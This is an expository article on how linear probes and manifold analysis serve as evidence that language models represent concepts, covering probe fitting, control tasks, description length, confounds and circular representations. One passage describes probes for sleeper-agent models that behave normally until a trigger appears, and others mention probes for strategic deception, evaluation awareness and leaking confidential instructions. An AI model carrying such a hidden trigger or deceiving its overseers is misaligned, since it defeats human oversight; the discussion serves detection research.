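# Linear probes and manifold analysis as evidence that a model represents a concept

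## What has to be shown, and what each method looks for

Linear probing and manifold analysis are methods for finding out whether a neural network represents a concept, such as the truth of a statement or the day of the week. Both start from the network's activations, the numbers it computes on the way from input to output. A linear probe tests whether a weighted sum of those numbers predicts the concept. Manifold analysis treats the activations for each input as a point in space and looks for the shape formed by the points for different values of the concept. Researchers offer both as evidence that a model represents a concept, and the strength of that evidence depends on what "represents" means.

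### Activations, concepts and the two methods

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each token position it keeps a running list of numbers, the residual stream. Every layer reads this list, computes an update and adds the update to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the stream after layer $\ell$ as

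$$h_\ell(x) = h_0(x) + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\big(\mathrm{Attn}_k + \mathrm{MLP}_k\big)$$

where $x$ is the input text and $h_0$ the list with which the token enters the network. $\mathrm{Attn}_k$ is the update from layer $k$'s attention module, which moves information between positions, and $\mathrm{MLP}_k$ the update from its multilayer perceptron, which works on each position separately. An activation is the list at one layer and one position. If it has 4,096 numbers, it is a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions, and each new input puts a point somewhere in that space.

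Both methods treat a concept as a variable with a set of possible values, such as true or false, the seven weekdays, or years. *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley, 2025) adds a distance between the values. For years, this is the number of years between them, and for dates, it is the shorter way around the calendar, so 31 December is next to 1 January. Without a distance of some kind, we can't say what shape the model's representation of the concept should have.

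To fit a linear probe, researchers collect a network's activations on inputs whose concept value they know. The probe multiplies an activation $h$ by a weight matrix $W$, which has one row for each possible value, and turns the resulting scores into probabilities with $g(h) = \mathrm{softmax}(Wh)$. For a numerical concept, a single weighted sum gives the prediction directly. Fitting changes only the probe's weights, and the network stays fixed. Researchers then judge the probe by how well it predicts the concept on inputs that were not used to fit it.

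A representation manifold is the curve or surface that activations trace as a continuous concept changes value. Modell and colleagues examined activations for the years of the twentieth century in layer 7 of GPT-2 small, an early language model. They isolated the part of each activation that concerned the year using a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as sums of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. The resulting points formed a single curve that bends through several dimensions. Their order along the curve matched the order of the years almost perfectly, with a Spearman rank correlation above 0.99.

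### Four claims in one sentence

"The model represents X" can mean four things. The first is presence, which means the activations carry information about X. The second is linear readability, which means a weighted sum of the activations recovers X. The third is that the values of X are arranged in activation space to match the structure of the concept. The fourth is use, which means changing the representation changes the model's output in the way we would expect for X. Papers shift between these meanings, though each can be true when the next one is not.

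A layer that gives different activations to different inputs carries information about every property that the input determines, including properties the rest of the network could never compute. A toy network from Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, shows that a linear probe may still be unable to read this information. Two of the network's inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, are each 0 or 1, and the concept is whether they are equal. Plotted on a plane, the four cases are the corners of a square, with the equal pairs on one diagonal and the unequal pairs on the other. No straight line separates the diagonals, so every linear probe on the inputs fails, even though the inputs determine whether they are equal. The next layer computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1)$, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero.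 These two numbers add up to 0 when the inputs are equal and to 1 when they differ, so a linear probe on this layer reads the concept without error, although the layer contains no information that was not already in the inputs.

A linear probe can identify a concept's values even when their arrangement in the model doesn't match the concept's structure. Suppose a model represents each day of the week as a vector of length 1, at right angles to the other six. A linear probe can identify every day, but each day is $\sqrt{2}$ away from every other. Monday is no closer to Tuesday than to Thursday, so the distances don't reflect the order of the week. The probe would also identify every day if the vectors were arranged in a ring, in order.

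The arrangement of a model's activations may match the structure of a concept without the model using that match. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, describes a map of Toronto whose owner can use it only to soak up spilled milk. Its lines still correspond to the streets, but nobody navigates by them. Similarly, a network layer may pass along structure from the input that later layers don't use for the task. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) cites earlier experiments in which probes found features that the model did not use for its task.

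The claims are not rungs of a ladder, though. A model could make good use of weekdays stored at right angles to one another, for instance to look up which shops open on which day. Evidence of use does not supply evidence of shape, and the methods divide accordingly:

| Method | Claims it addresses | What a positive result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Presence, linear readability | How the values are arranged; whether the output depends on them |
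| Shape analysis | Matching arrangement | Whether the output depends on the arrangement |
| Intervention | Use | The overall shape, unless the change follows it |

An intervention is a deliberate change to an activation while the model runs. In *The World Inside Neural Networks*, Goodfire trained a small model to predict the next picture of a simulated car in a valley, fitted a curve through the activations for different car positions, then moved an activation along the curve. The car in the predicted picture moved up and down the hill. This kind of experiment gives evidence about both arrangement and use, which is why the last cell of the table has an exception.

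### Harding's three criteria

In machine learning, "representation" is often just another word for an activation, so a model represents things by definition. Philosophers of cognitive science mean something narrower, which *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) describes as exploitable encoding of information. In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (2023), the philosopher Jacqueline Harding turned this narrower sense into tests. On her account, the activations a system produces over a task's inputs represent a property if they carry information about the property, the system uses that information to perform the task, and an activation could, at least in principle, misrepresent the property. Harding offers these criteria as building blocks for a theory of representation, not as a definition, though she allows that practitioners could treat them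 as roughly necessary and sufficient.

A probe that predicts a property on unseen inputs shows that the activations carry information about it. The information that activations $h$ carry about a property $Z$ is $I(Z;h) = H(Z) - H(Z \mid h)$, the initial uncertainty about $Z$ minus the uncertainty that remains once $h$ is known. A probe's expected cross-entropy can't be lower than the remaining uncertainty, so subtracting it from $H(Z)$ gives a lower bound on the information. For example, with seven equally common weekdays, the initial uncertainty is $\log_2 7$, or about 2.8 bits, so a probe with an expected cross-entropy of 0.5 bits shows that the activations carry at least 2.3 bits. A poor probe doesn't give an upper bound, because a better one may exist. A failed linear probe is therefore evidence that the property isn't linearly readable, but it doesn't settle whether the information is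 present.

To show that a model uses a property, Harding requires an intervention that makes the activation less informative about that property while leaving other properties alone. She checks both conditions with probes. Every plausible probe for the property should become less certain, and probes for other properties should make the same predictions as before. The output must then get worse in a way that fits the property. For example, a model might continue "the man with the children" with "is" at 99% and "are" at 1%. If it relies on whether the subject is singular, removing that information should bring the two verbs close to 50% each. A change to 99% "was" and 1% "were" might also make the output worse, but it would not be evidence that the model uses the singular/plural distinction.

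Misrepresentation accounts for errors. Harding imagines that BERT, an older language model trained further to judge grammar, rejects the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room". One hypothesis is that BERT has represented "waltzes" as a verb. To test this, we can shift the activation towards "noun", again holding other properties steady, and check whether the model now rates the sentence as more acceptable. A model with no information about parts of speech could not make this mistake, because it would not represent the word as a verb at all. Geiger and colleagues, including Harding, later pointed out that whenever a network errs on some input, a slightly different algorithm with the error built in fits the network perfectly. Calling the output a mistake therefore means preferring the simpler description to the more accurate one, and that preference needs a defence, for example that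 simpler descriptions predict better on new inputs.

Harding's three criteria closely match presence and use, but they don't cover arrangement, so a study could satisfy all three without giving any evidence that the weekdays form a circle. Nobody knows how the later layers decode a property, so Harding uses probes in their place and suggests, as a working assumption open to revision, that the probes should be linear and as small as possible.

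Yetman objects that the criteria tie representation to a single task. They show only that "the system represents Z in task D", and he thinks this loses much of what made the notion of representation useful. A map of Toronto explains how its owner gets from any point in the city to any other, not only from Union Station to the Eaton Centre. Harding can answer that every experiment uses some set of inputs and justifies only the conclusions those inputs support. That seems right as a rule for reporting experiments, but it concedes that the criteria don't establish the unqualified claim that a system represents Z. Geiger and colleagues share the worry that a variable researchers find by supervised search may exist only on the narrow range of inputs they searched. To claim without qualification that a model represents the weekday, researchers need results from several different tasks in which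 the weekday matters.

### Why "linear versus nonlinear" misleads

Much of the work on probes rests on the linear representation hypothesis. In the form given by Park, Choe and Veitch, in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis in Language Models*, it holds that language models represent high-level concepts as directions. Barez and colleagues write the strong version, which covers all concepts, as

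$$h(x) \approx \sum_i \alpha_i\,\phi_i$$

Each concept $i$ has one fixed direction $\phi_i$, and the number $\alpha_i$ is how strongly the concept is present in the input $x$. In a weaker version, this holds for only some concepts. This description suits variables that are present to a greater or lesser degree, but it fits the weekday poorly, because a single strength would place the days along a line and put Sunday and Monday, which are consecutive, at opposite ends.

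The multidimensional form of the hypothesis relaxes one condition. Modell and colleagues, adapting earlier work by Engels and others, state it as

$$\Psi(x) = \sum_{f \in F(x)} \rho_f(x)\, v_f(x), \qquad v_f(x) \in V_f$$

Here $\Psi(x)$ is the activation and $F(x)$ is the set of concepts present in the input. Each concept $f$ has its own linear subspace $V_f$, which may be a line, a plane or something larger. The number $\rho_f(x)$ gives the concept's strength, and the unit vector $v_f(x)$ in $V_f$ gives its value. The one-direction form is the special case where $v_f$ is constant. If $V_f$ is a plane, $v_f$ can move around a circle as the value changes, with coordinates $(\cos\theta, \sin\theta)$.

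A circle is curved, but it lies in a flat plane. A weekday circle therefore contradicts the one-direction form of the hypothesis but agrees with the multidimensional form. Goodfire concede in a note that "linear" has several principled definitions, some of which allow curved geometry. Curvature may even help linear operations. Modell and colleagues suggest that a curve that bends through extra dimensions lets later layers compute more functions of the value using only weighted sums.

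Both formulas add the contributions of many concepts into one vector, which is called superposition. The superposition hypothesis is that models encode many more concepts than their activations have dimensions. A space of $d$ dimensions has room for only $d$ directions at right angles to each other, but for far more that are nearly so, and concepts encoded along these directions interfere only slightly if few of them occur in any one input. On this account, a linear probe works because the interference is low enough for regression to recover one concept from the sum. Shape analysis must first separate a concept's contribution from the rest, which is why the study of years used a sparse autoencoder. Barez and colleagues stress that superposition in large language models remains a hypothesis. The usual evidence for it is that single neurons respond to several unrelated concepts, but they cite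 work by Lecomte and others in which this happened even though the concepts did not outnumber the neurons.

A representation that no linear probe can read is different from one that forms a curve in a plane, such as a circle. Geiger and colleagues describe small recurrent networks, studied by Csordás and others, that learned to repeat a sequence of symbols. In these networks, a vector's direction stores which symbol it is, and its order of magnitude stores the symbol's position in the sequence. Symbols at different positions therefore share the same directions at different scales, like the layers of an onion, so the third symbol has no line or plane of its own to project onto. Geiger and colleagues wrote in 2025 that they knew of no nonlinearly stored variable that plays a causal role in a pretrained large language model, whereas multidimensional linear features had already been found. Barez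 and colleagues list both the circles and the onions as counterexamples to the linear hypothesis, which is correct under their definition that each concept is a single direction. But linear probes can work on the circles, so a reader who takes both to be "nonlinear" in the same sense will wrongly expect them to fail there.

Manifold analysis also differs from nonlinear probing, though the same confusion makes them look alike. A nonlinear probe is a small neural network trained to predict the concept. *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?* (2026) compares one with a linear probe to test whether information is absent or present in nonlinear form. *Probing the Latent World* (2026) describes a limitation of probes in general, which is that they yield an accuracy figure but no structure to examine further. Manifold analysis yields that structure, and it can begin with only linear steps,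 such as averaging the activations that share a value and projecting the averages onto a few directions. A nonlinear probe may score equally well on seven clusters scattered at random and on seven clusters in a ring. Its score therefore doesn't reveal a curve even if it beats a linear probe, and a curve may still be there if the two probes do equally well.

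## Fitting a linear probe and checking its score

A linear probe is simple to fit, but it can easily score well for reasons unrelated to the concept. A high score is evidence that the concept is linearly readable only if the probe would have scored lower on activations from which the concept can't be read. Most of the work is therefore in choosing the data and making comparisons after the fit.

### From inputs to a held-out score

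Researchers begin with inputs that differ in the concept and in as little else as possible. To probe for truth, they might pair "Paris is in France" with "Paris is in Spain", then add "Madrid is in Spain" and "Madrid is in France". Across all four sentences, neither the city nor the country alone predicts whether a sentence is true. With only the first two, a probe that detected the word "Spain" would look like a probe for falsehood.

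The probe also needs one vector per input, but the network produces an activation for every token at every layer. EleutherAI's *Attention Probes* lists the usual options of probing each token separately, taking the last token or averaging over all of them, and adds a probe that learns how much weight to give each token. The right choice depends on the concept. In a model that reads from left to right, the activation at "Paris" doesn't depend on the words after it, so a probe for truth needs an activation from the last word or later. Averaging over tokens can dilute a concept that only a few of them carry. Researchers usually fit a separate probe at each layer, and Barez and colleagues recommend reporting the trend across layers as well as the peak.

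For a concept with a fixed set of values, the standard fit is logistic regression. It looks for the weights $W$ and constants $b$ that minimise

$$\mathcal{L}(W,b) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log\big[\mathrm{softmax}(W h_i + b)\big]_{y_i} + \lambda \lVert W \rVert^2$$

where $h_i$ is the $i$-th of $n$ training activations and $y_i$ its correct value. The first term is the cross-entropy, which is small when the probe gives high probability to the correct values. For a numerical concept such as a year, ridge regression minimises the squared error instead:

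$$\mathcal{L}(w,b) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \big(y_i - w^\top h_i - b\big)^2 + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2$$

In both formulas, $\lambda$ sets the strength of a penalty on large weights. The penalty limits overfitting, because a probe needs large weights to exploit tiny accidental differences between training examples. Logistic regression also needs the penalty when the probe can separate the training classes perfectly. In that case, scaling up the weights always lowers the cross-entropy, so without a penalty the fit never converges.

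The training data can't determine $\lambda$, because a smaller penalty always fits them at least as well. Researchers therefore divide the data into three parts. They fit the weights on the training part, choose the penalty, layer and token position on the validation part, and score the finished probe once on the test part. In cross-validation, several slices of the data each serve in turn as the validation part. In *Beyond Decodability*, Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026) used cross-validation to choose among nine penalties between 0.001 and 100,000, then scored their ridge probes on a separate fifth of the data. Paraphrases of one statement should go in the same part, or the probe will be tested on reworded versions of its training examples.

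Choosing the layer with the best test score would inflate the reported score. Suppose a true/false concept cannot be read from any of a network's 41 layers, and a researcher tests each layer's probe on 100 examples. Each score will typically fall within about five points of 50%, but the best of the 41 will average about 61% if the layers' errors are independent. Neighbouring layers make similar errors, so the real inflation is smaller, but not zero.

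### Why a training score proves nothing

A true/false probe on 4,096-dimensional activations has 4,096 weights and a constant to adjust. This is enough freedom to fit labels that have no connection with the activations, and a count published by Thomas Cover in 1965 shows how often that happens. Take $n$ points in $d$ dimensions, in general position, which means that no hyperplane (a line in two dimensions, a plane in three) passes through more than $d$ of them. There are $2^n$ ways to label the points true or false. The number that a linear probe can fit without error is

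$$S(n,d) = 2\sum_{k=0}^{d}\binom{n-1}{k}$$

The formula comes from adding the points one at a time. Any hyperplane that separates the existing $n$ points puts the new one on one side or the other, so every separable labelling extends in at least one way. It extends in both ways if some separating hyperplane passes through the new point, since a slight tilt then puts the point on either side. Requiring the hyperplane to pass through a given point removes one degree of freedom, so this happens for $S(n,d-1)$ labellings. Hence $S(n+1,d) = S(n,d) + S(n,d-1)$, and the sum above satisfies this rule.

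For the four corners of a square, the formula gives $2(1+3+3) = 14$ labellings, out of 16, that a linear probe can separate. In the other two, opposite corners share a label and adjacent corners differ, as in the toy network whose inputs no linear probe could sort into equal and unequal pairs.

In 4,096 dimensions, the sum includes every binomial coefficient for up to 4,097 points, so all $2^n$ labellings are separable. For 8,194 points, it includes exactly half of the coefficients by symmetry, so half of all labellings are still separable. The separable fraction drops abruptly, from almost every labelling of 7,500 points to almost none of 9,000. A probe that fits 4,000 training statements perfectly would therefore have fit them just as well if their true/false labels had been random.

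A probe trained on random labels scores at chance on new statements, so researchers report accuracy on held-out data. But a held-out score reveals memorising only if what the probe memorised doesn't help it classify the held-out statements.

### Control tasks and memorised words

Most English words nearly always have the same part of speech. A probe can therefore do well by memorising each word's usual tag, even on held-out sentences, which reuse most of the same words. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tested for this by giving each distinct word a random tag from the real set of 45, drawn with the real frequencies. A word kept its tag wherever it appeared, so "dog" might be a preposition in every sentence. A probe can learn these tags only by memorising the one assigned to each word. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task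 minus its accuracy on this control task.

They applied the test to ELMo, a recurrent language model from 2018. On its first recurrent layer, a linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The nonlinear probe scored slightly higher on the real tags, but it could have achieved almost the same accuracy by memorising words.

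A smaller probe loses little accuracy on the real task. When Hewitt and Liang cut the hidden layer to ten units, accuracy fell to 97.2% on the real task and 80.6% on the control task. Limiting the linear probe to ten directions gave 97.0% and 64.0%. Dropout, then the most popular way of restraining probes, did not reliably improve selectivity. Selectivity is therefore useful for choosing a probe's settings as well as for judging its result.

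The control also changes how the layers compare. The figures below are for linear probes, with control accuracy calculated from the other two columns. The untrained network is a recurrent layer with random weights that takes ELMo's trained word vectors as input.

| Activations | Part of speech (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |
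| ELMo, layer 1 | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| ELMo, layer 2 | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |

Probes on layer 1 have higher accuracy but lower selectivity than probes on layer 2. Hewitt and Liang suggest that individual words are easier to recognise in layer 1, so a probe there can rely on them more.

The same figures count against their claim that only the probe itself can learn a control task. All three rows use the same kind of probe, yet control accuracy varies by more than ten points, so it must depend on the activations too. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) raises this objection after a puzzling result. Its method, which presents the task to the language model as a prompt, scored 74.48% on a control task, only 19.80 points below its score on the real one. This made it the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests had suggested the opposite.

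*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects to the design of the control task. In real English, "love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, but in a control task it always has the same tag. The ideal probe for a control task therefore only memorises, and how well a probe memorises a list tells us little about other ways it might learn grammar for itself. Low selectivity shows only that the probe could have memorised the real tags, not that it did, so selectivity is best read as a check for one particular shortcut, memorisation.

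For other concepts, the control has to let the probe use whatever shortcut the researcher suspects. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which activations from a model's written-out reasoning would lead to success when copied into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. One control gave all activations at the same position a single random label. Another shuffled the real labels among activations at the same position, which kept position as informative as before but removed any other link between activations and labels. Probes trained on the real labels beat those trained on the shuffled labels by an average AUROC of 0.284 on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B. AUROC is the probability that a probe scores a random positive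 example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

### How much data the probe needs

Accuracy measures how well a probe performs after training, but not how much effort it took to reach that performance. A probe that memorises labels must be trained on nearly every word before it does well, whereas one that finds a clear pattern in the activations needs only a few examples. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) measures this effort as the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the activations.

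In their online code, sender and receiver agree on a type of probe and a training procedure. The sender transmits a first small block of labels at full price, $\log_2 K$ bits each for $K$ possible values. Both sides then fit the same probe to the labels sent so far and use its predictions to compress the next block. They refit it on everything sent and continue until the data run out. The total is

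$$L = t_1 \log_2 K - \sum_{i=1}^{S-1} \log_2 p_{\theta_i}\big(y_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}} \mid h_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\big)$$

where the $i$-th of $S$ blocks ends at example $t_i$, and $\theta_i$ stands for the probe fitted to the first $t_i$ examples. With 45 tags, a label costs about 5.5 bits at full price. Once the probe gives the correct tag a probability of 99%, it costs about 0.01 bits. A probe that learns early therefore sends most of the labels almost free.

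Voita and Titov repeated the part-of-speech experiment on ELMo's first layer with a probe that had two hidden layers. Accuracy was 97.5% on the real tags and 91.9% on the random ones, but the code for the random tags was more than five times as long, at 515 kilobits against 96. On ELMo's word vectors, which carry no context, accuracy was higher on the random tags, at 96.3% against 93.7%, but their code was still longer, at 302 kilobits against 173. Across ten probe settings on these vectors, the random tags had the higher accuracy in eight and the shorter code in none.

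They also tried a version that explicitly includes the bits needed to describe the probe's weights in the code length and prunes weights that don't save enough bits to justify keeping them. Starting from two hidden layers of 1,000 units each, it kept 55 and 35 units for the real tags and 272 and 260 for the random ones. The two versions agreed closely, and the online code is easier to use because it needs only ordinary probes fitted to growing portions of the data. Code length grows with the number of examples and depends on the type of probe, so comparisons make sense only when both stay the same.

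### An untrained copy of the model

In the table above, a linear probe scored 96.3% on a network with an untrained recurrent layer and 96.6% on ELMo's second layer. Random weights scramble their input but can preserve the information in it, and a random recurrent layer also mixes in information from neighbouring words. A probe can therefore predict many properties of a text from a network that has learned nothing about them.

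Researchers probe an untrained copy of a model to check whether training explains a good score. If the copy scores as well as the trained model, the concept is still linearly readable, but training can't be the reason. In the ELMo comparison, the copy kept the trained model's word vectors, so the comparison tested only what training had added in the layers above them. Testing the whole model requires a copy with all its weights random.

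Code length distinguishes trained from untrained networks more clearly than accuracy does. In a different set of experiments, Voita and Titov found that probes for part of speech were 97.8% accurate on ELMo's first layer and 95.7% accurate on the same layer of a copy with random weights above the word vectors. The code length was 192 kilobits for the trained layer and 294 for the random one. The accuracy gap was larger for relations between two phrases, such as a tool and its user, where the trained layer scored 75.2% and the random one 69.1%.

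### Cues that travel with the concept

A probe can pass all these checks and still have found the wrong concept. If all examples of the concept share some other easily recognised feature, such as a layout or a typical word, the probe can learn that feature from few examples and apply it to held-out data from the same source. Control tasks and code length won't reveal the error, because the probe has learned a real pattern rather than memorised its training examples.

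Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) give a clear example of the problem in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*. They took 250 questions from each of three benchmarks, representing deduction, induction and abduction (the search for the best explanation), and fitted linear probes to the language model Qwen3-14B's activations at the last token of each question. At layer 32 of 40, the probes identified the type of reasoning with 100% cross-validated accuracy, compared with 33.3% for guessing. But the benchmarks also differ in vocabulary and style, and the abductive one offers two answer options while the others offer four.

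To remove these differences, Sahoo and colleagues used ridge regression to predict each activation from the name of its benchmark, the number of options and the length of the model's response. They subtracted the prediction and fitted new probes to what was left. Accuracy fell to about 33.5%, and they concluded that the probes had detected format.

That conclusion is too strong, because each benchmark in this dataset contains only one type of reasoning, and each type appears in only one benchmark. Subtracting what the benchmark's name predicts therefore makes the average activations of the three classes almost identical. When class averages coincide, the best weights for a logistic probe are all zero, so accuracy would have fallen to chance even if the model did represent types of reasoning. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that the subtraction may remove genuine signal, and leave for future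 work a milder version that subtracts only option count and response length. Their experiment shows that reasoning type can't be separated from format in these data, which undermines the 100% score as evidence. Comparing only the two four-option benchmarks didn't help, since the probes still separated them almost perfectly. Testing whether the model represents types of reasoning would require a dataset with all three types in the same format and from the same source.

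Researchers can also remove the suspected cue from the text. *The Illusion of Intent* examines linear probes that flag malicious requests to AI agents. Removing the most predictive words reduced AUROC from 1.0 to below 0.10 across several language models, so the probes clearly depended on those words. But a probe with no useful information would score about 0.5, and a score below 0.10 means that it ranked harmless prompts above malicious ones almost every time. The edited harmless and malicious prompts must still have differed systematically in a way that reversed the probe's ranking. The result therefore doesn't show that the activations contain no information about intent. To test for that, researchers could fit a new probe to harmless and malicious prompts that share the same vocabulary, and the paper proposes training on pairs of this kind.

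Another option is to keep the same probe and change the source of the data. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* does this for probes said to detect whether a model recognises that it is being tested. Test questions usually have a typical benchmark layout, unlike ordinary requests, so the paper varied layout and context separately. The probes responded overwhelmingly to layout and failed on free-form prompts, whatever their style.

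Some probes do work on new data. In *I've Decided to Leak* (2025), linear probes predicted whether a model was about to reveal its confidential instructions, and their AUROC stayed above 0.90 on new instructions and new attacks. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* uses a harder test. It trains probes on contrasting pairs and role-play, then tests them on more realistic scenarios, including one about insider trading. It also evaluates them at a threshold that falsely flags no more than 1% of ordinary conversations. Success on new data is stronger evidence that a probe detects the concept if those data break the link between the concept and the suspected cue. New attacks that share their wording with the old ones, for example, would reveal little about whether the probe relies on that wording.

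A probe can transfer well to new inputs without showing that its direction represents the intended concept. Barez and colleagues describe work by MacDiarmid and others on "sleeper agents", models trained to behave normally until a trigger appears in the prompt. The probe was the difference between the average activation on prompts where the model answers "yes" to a question about its behaviour, such as whether it is doing something dangerous, and the average on prompts where it answers "no". These prompts contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour, yet the probe separated triggered from ordinary inputs with an AUROC above 0.99. MacDiarmid and others explain that the activations for the two kinds of input lie so far apart that many directions would separate them. The probe therefore detects triggered inputs well, but its score is weak evidence that its direction represents "danger".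 Scoring random directions on the same data would show how much better the chosen one does.

### Why two scores are not two amounts

A higher probe score for one concept than for another does not show that the model represents the first more strongly. Shen and colleagues used linear probes on the activations of wav2vec2, a speech model with 12 transformer layers. At their best layers, the probes identified the speaker with 94.5% accuracy (layer 12) and the phone, or speech sound, with 70.3% (layer 9), each averaged over classes. But from layer 5 to layer 9, phones had the higher score, so the ranking depends on the layer. The two tasks also differ in their number of classes and in difficulty, so their scores have no common scale.

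A perfect adjustment for difficulty wouldn't solve the problem, because a probe's accuracy depends on the distance between the classes relative to the spread within them, not on the distance alone. Suppose one concept shifts the activation up or down by 0.1 along some direction, and the other variation along that direction has a standard deviation of 0.01. A second concept shifts the activation up or down by 10 along a different direction, where the other variation has a standard deviation of 10. A linear probe reads the first concept almost without error and the second with about 84% accuracy, yet the second accounts for 10,000 times as much of the variance in the activations.

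To measure contributions on a common scale, Shen and colleagues reverse the direction of prediction. Their encoding probe is a ridge regression that predicts the activations from a set of known features, including the speaker, the phone probabilities and 25 acoustic measurements such as pitch. They record the share of variance the regression leaves unexplained, then remove one feature and fit it again. The contribution of feature $f$ is

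$$\Delta_f = U(\text{all features except } f) - U(\text{all features})$$

where $U$ is the unexplained share on test data. In the original wav2vec2, removing the phone features or the acoustic features increased $U$ more than removing the speaker did, at every layer, even though the speaker had the higher peak score on the ordinary probes. In a version trained further to recognise speakers, removing the speaker left almost all the variance in the top layers unexplained, and removing phones made hardly any difference. An ordinary probe could still read phones from those layers well above the baseline.

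The encoding probe also helps separate correlated concepts. A part-of-speech probe may be relying on word identity, so Shen and colleagues included both word vectors and grammatical features in the regression. Removing the grammatical features still made the predictions worse, both in BERT and in the speech models. The activations therefore contain grammatical information beyond what a linear model can get from the word vectors.

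These contributions are also biased, because a feature described by more numbers can explain more variance. When Shen and colleagues compressed their word vectors from 100 dimensions to 25, the contribution of words fell to about 57% of its original value, and with 10 dimensions it fell to about 29%. They therefore trust comparisons of one feature across models more than rankings of different features. But this bias can't explain the low contribution of speakers, because speakers took up far more columns in the regression than the 25 acoustic measurements did. Each speaker had its own column, and since the most common speaker made up about 0.4% of the data, there must have been at least about 250 speakers.

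Later layers may rely on a direction even if activations vary little along it, so variance doesn't measure a direction's importance to the model either. Only an intervention can show whether later layers rely on it.

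## What a linear probe can read from a curved representation

Linear probes and manifold analysis use the same activations, so their results constrain each other. If we know the curve that a concept's values trace, we can work out in advance which questions about the concept we can answer with a linear probe. Inferring the curve from probe scores is much harder, because very different curves can give the same score.

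### The functions a probe can recover

Suppose an activation $x$ is the sum of a part that depends on the concept's value $z$ and a part that doesn't:

$$x = \phi(z) + \eta, \qquad \phi(z) = u_1 f_1(z) + \dots + u_d f_d(z)$$

The vectors $u_k$ are fixed directions in activation space, none of which is a weighted sum of the others. Each function $f_k$ gives the distance the activation moves along $u_k$ when the concept has value $z$. For a circle of weekdays, $f_1$ and $f_2$ are the cosine and sine of the day's angle, and $u_1$ and $u_2$ span the plane of the circle. The term $\eta$ is the rest of the activation, which we assume is statistically independent of $z$. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (Modell, 2026) uses the same setting.

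With weights $w$ and a constant $b$, a linear probe's output is

$$w^\top x + b = \sum_{k=1}^{d} (w^\top u_k)\, f_k(z) + w^\top \eta + b$$

If we average this output over all inputs that share a value of $z$, the term $w^\top\eta$ contributes the same constant for every value, because $\eta$ is independent of $z$. The average output is therefore a weighted sum of the $f_k$ plus a constant. Because the directions $u_k$ are linearly independent, we can choose $w$ to produce any set of weights $w^\top u_k$. The functions of $z$ that a linear probe can recover are therefore exactly the weighted sums of $f_1, \dots, f_d$ and a constant.

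If the probe's target is some function $g(z)$, its expected squared error splits in two:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(g(z) - w^\top x - b)^2\big] = \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(g(z) - \textstyle\sum_k a_k f_k(z) - c\big)^2\Big] + \mathrm{Var}(w^\top \eta)$$

with $a_k = w^\top u_k$ and $c = b + w^\top\mathbb{E}[\eta]$. The expectation on the right measures how far $g$ lies from the functions that the shape makes available, and no amount of training data can reduce it below that distance. The variance is interference from the rest of the activation, which a probe can avoid only if it can find weights that ignore $\eta$ and still respond to the $u_k$.

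Modell proves a related result in the other direction, about the functions of $z$ that a linear probe predicts best. The first is the best-predicted function with mean zero and unit variance, and each later one is the best-predicted such function that is uncorrelated with all the earlier ones. The first $d$ of these functions span the same space as $f_1, \dots, f_d$. The shape therefore determines which functions a linear probe can read, and searching for readable functions, which is the idea behind Modell's Manifold Probe, recovers the shape's components.

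The weak point in the derivation is the assumption that $\eta$ is independent of $z$. If a dataset's sentences about Saturday mention football more often than its other sentences do, the average of $\eta$ changes with the day, and a probe can recover "Saturday" from the football alone. Shape analysis needs balanced data just as much, because otherwise the centroids, the average activations for each day, trace $\phi(z) + \mathbb{E}[\eta \mid z]$ rather than $\phi(z)$.

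### Seven days on a circle

Suppose a model places the seven weekdays at equal steps around a circle, without noise. A linear probe on these activations can produce only functions of the form $a\cos\theta + b\sin\theta + c$, where $\theta$ is the day's angle. Each is a single wave that rises and falls once over the week.

Suppose a linear probe is trained to predict the day number, from 1 for Monday to 7 for Sunday. The number rises steadily and then drops from 7 to 1, but the probe's predictions can only follow a single wave. The best linear probe predicts 3.0 for Monday, 1.8 for Tuesday, 2.2 for Wednesday, 4.0 for Thursday, 5.8 for Friday, 6.2 for Saturday and 5.0 for Sunday. It puts Monday after Wednesday and explains only 66% of the variance in day numbers ($R^2 = 0.66$). The activations have no noise, so more data would not help.

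For a yes/no question, the probe outputs yes wherever its wave is above some threshold. A single wave crosses a threshold at most twice per turn, so the yes days must form one unbroken run around the circle. The probe can therefore separate the weekend from the weekdays, but not Monday, Wednesday and Friday from the other days. There are 21 ways to choose two of the seven gaps between neighbouring days as boundaries, and either side can be yes, which gives 42 labellings. Adding the two in which every day has the same answer brings the total to 44 of the 128 possible labellings. Cover's formula gives the same number for seven points in a plane.

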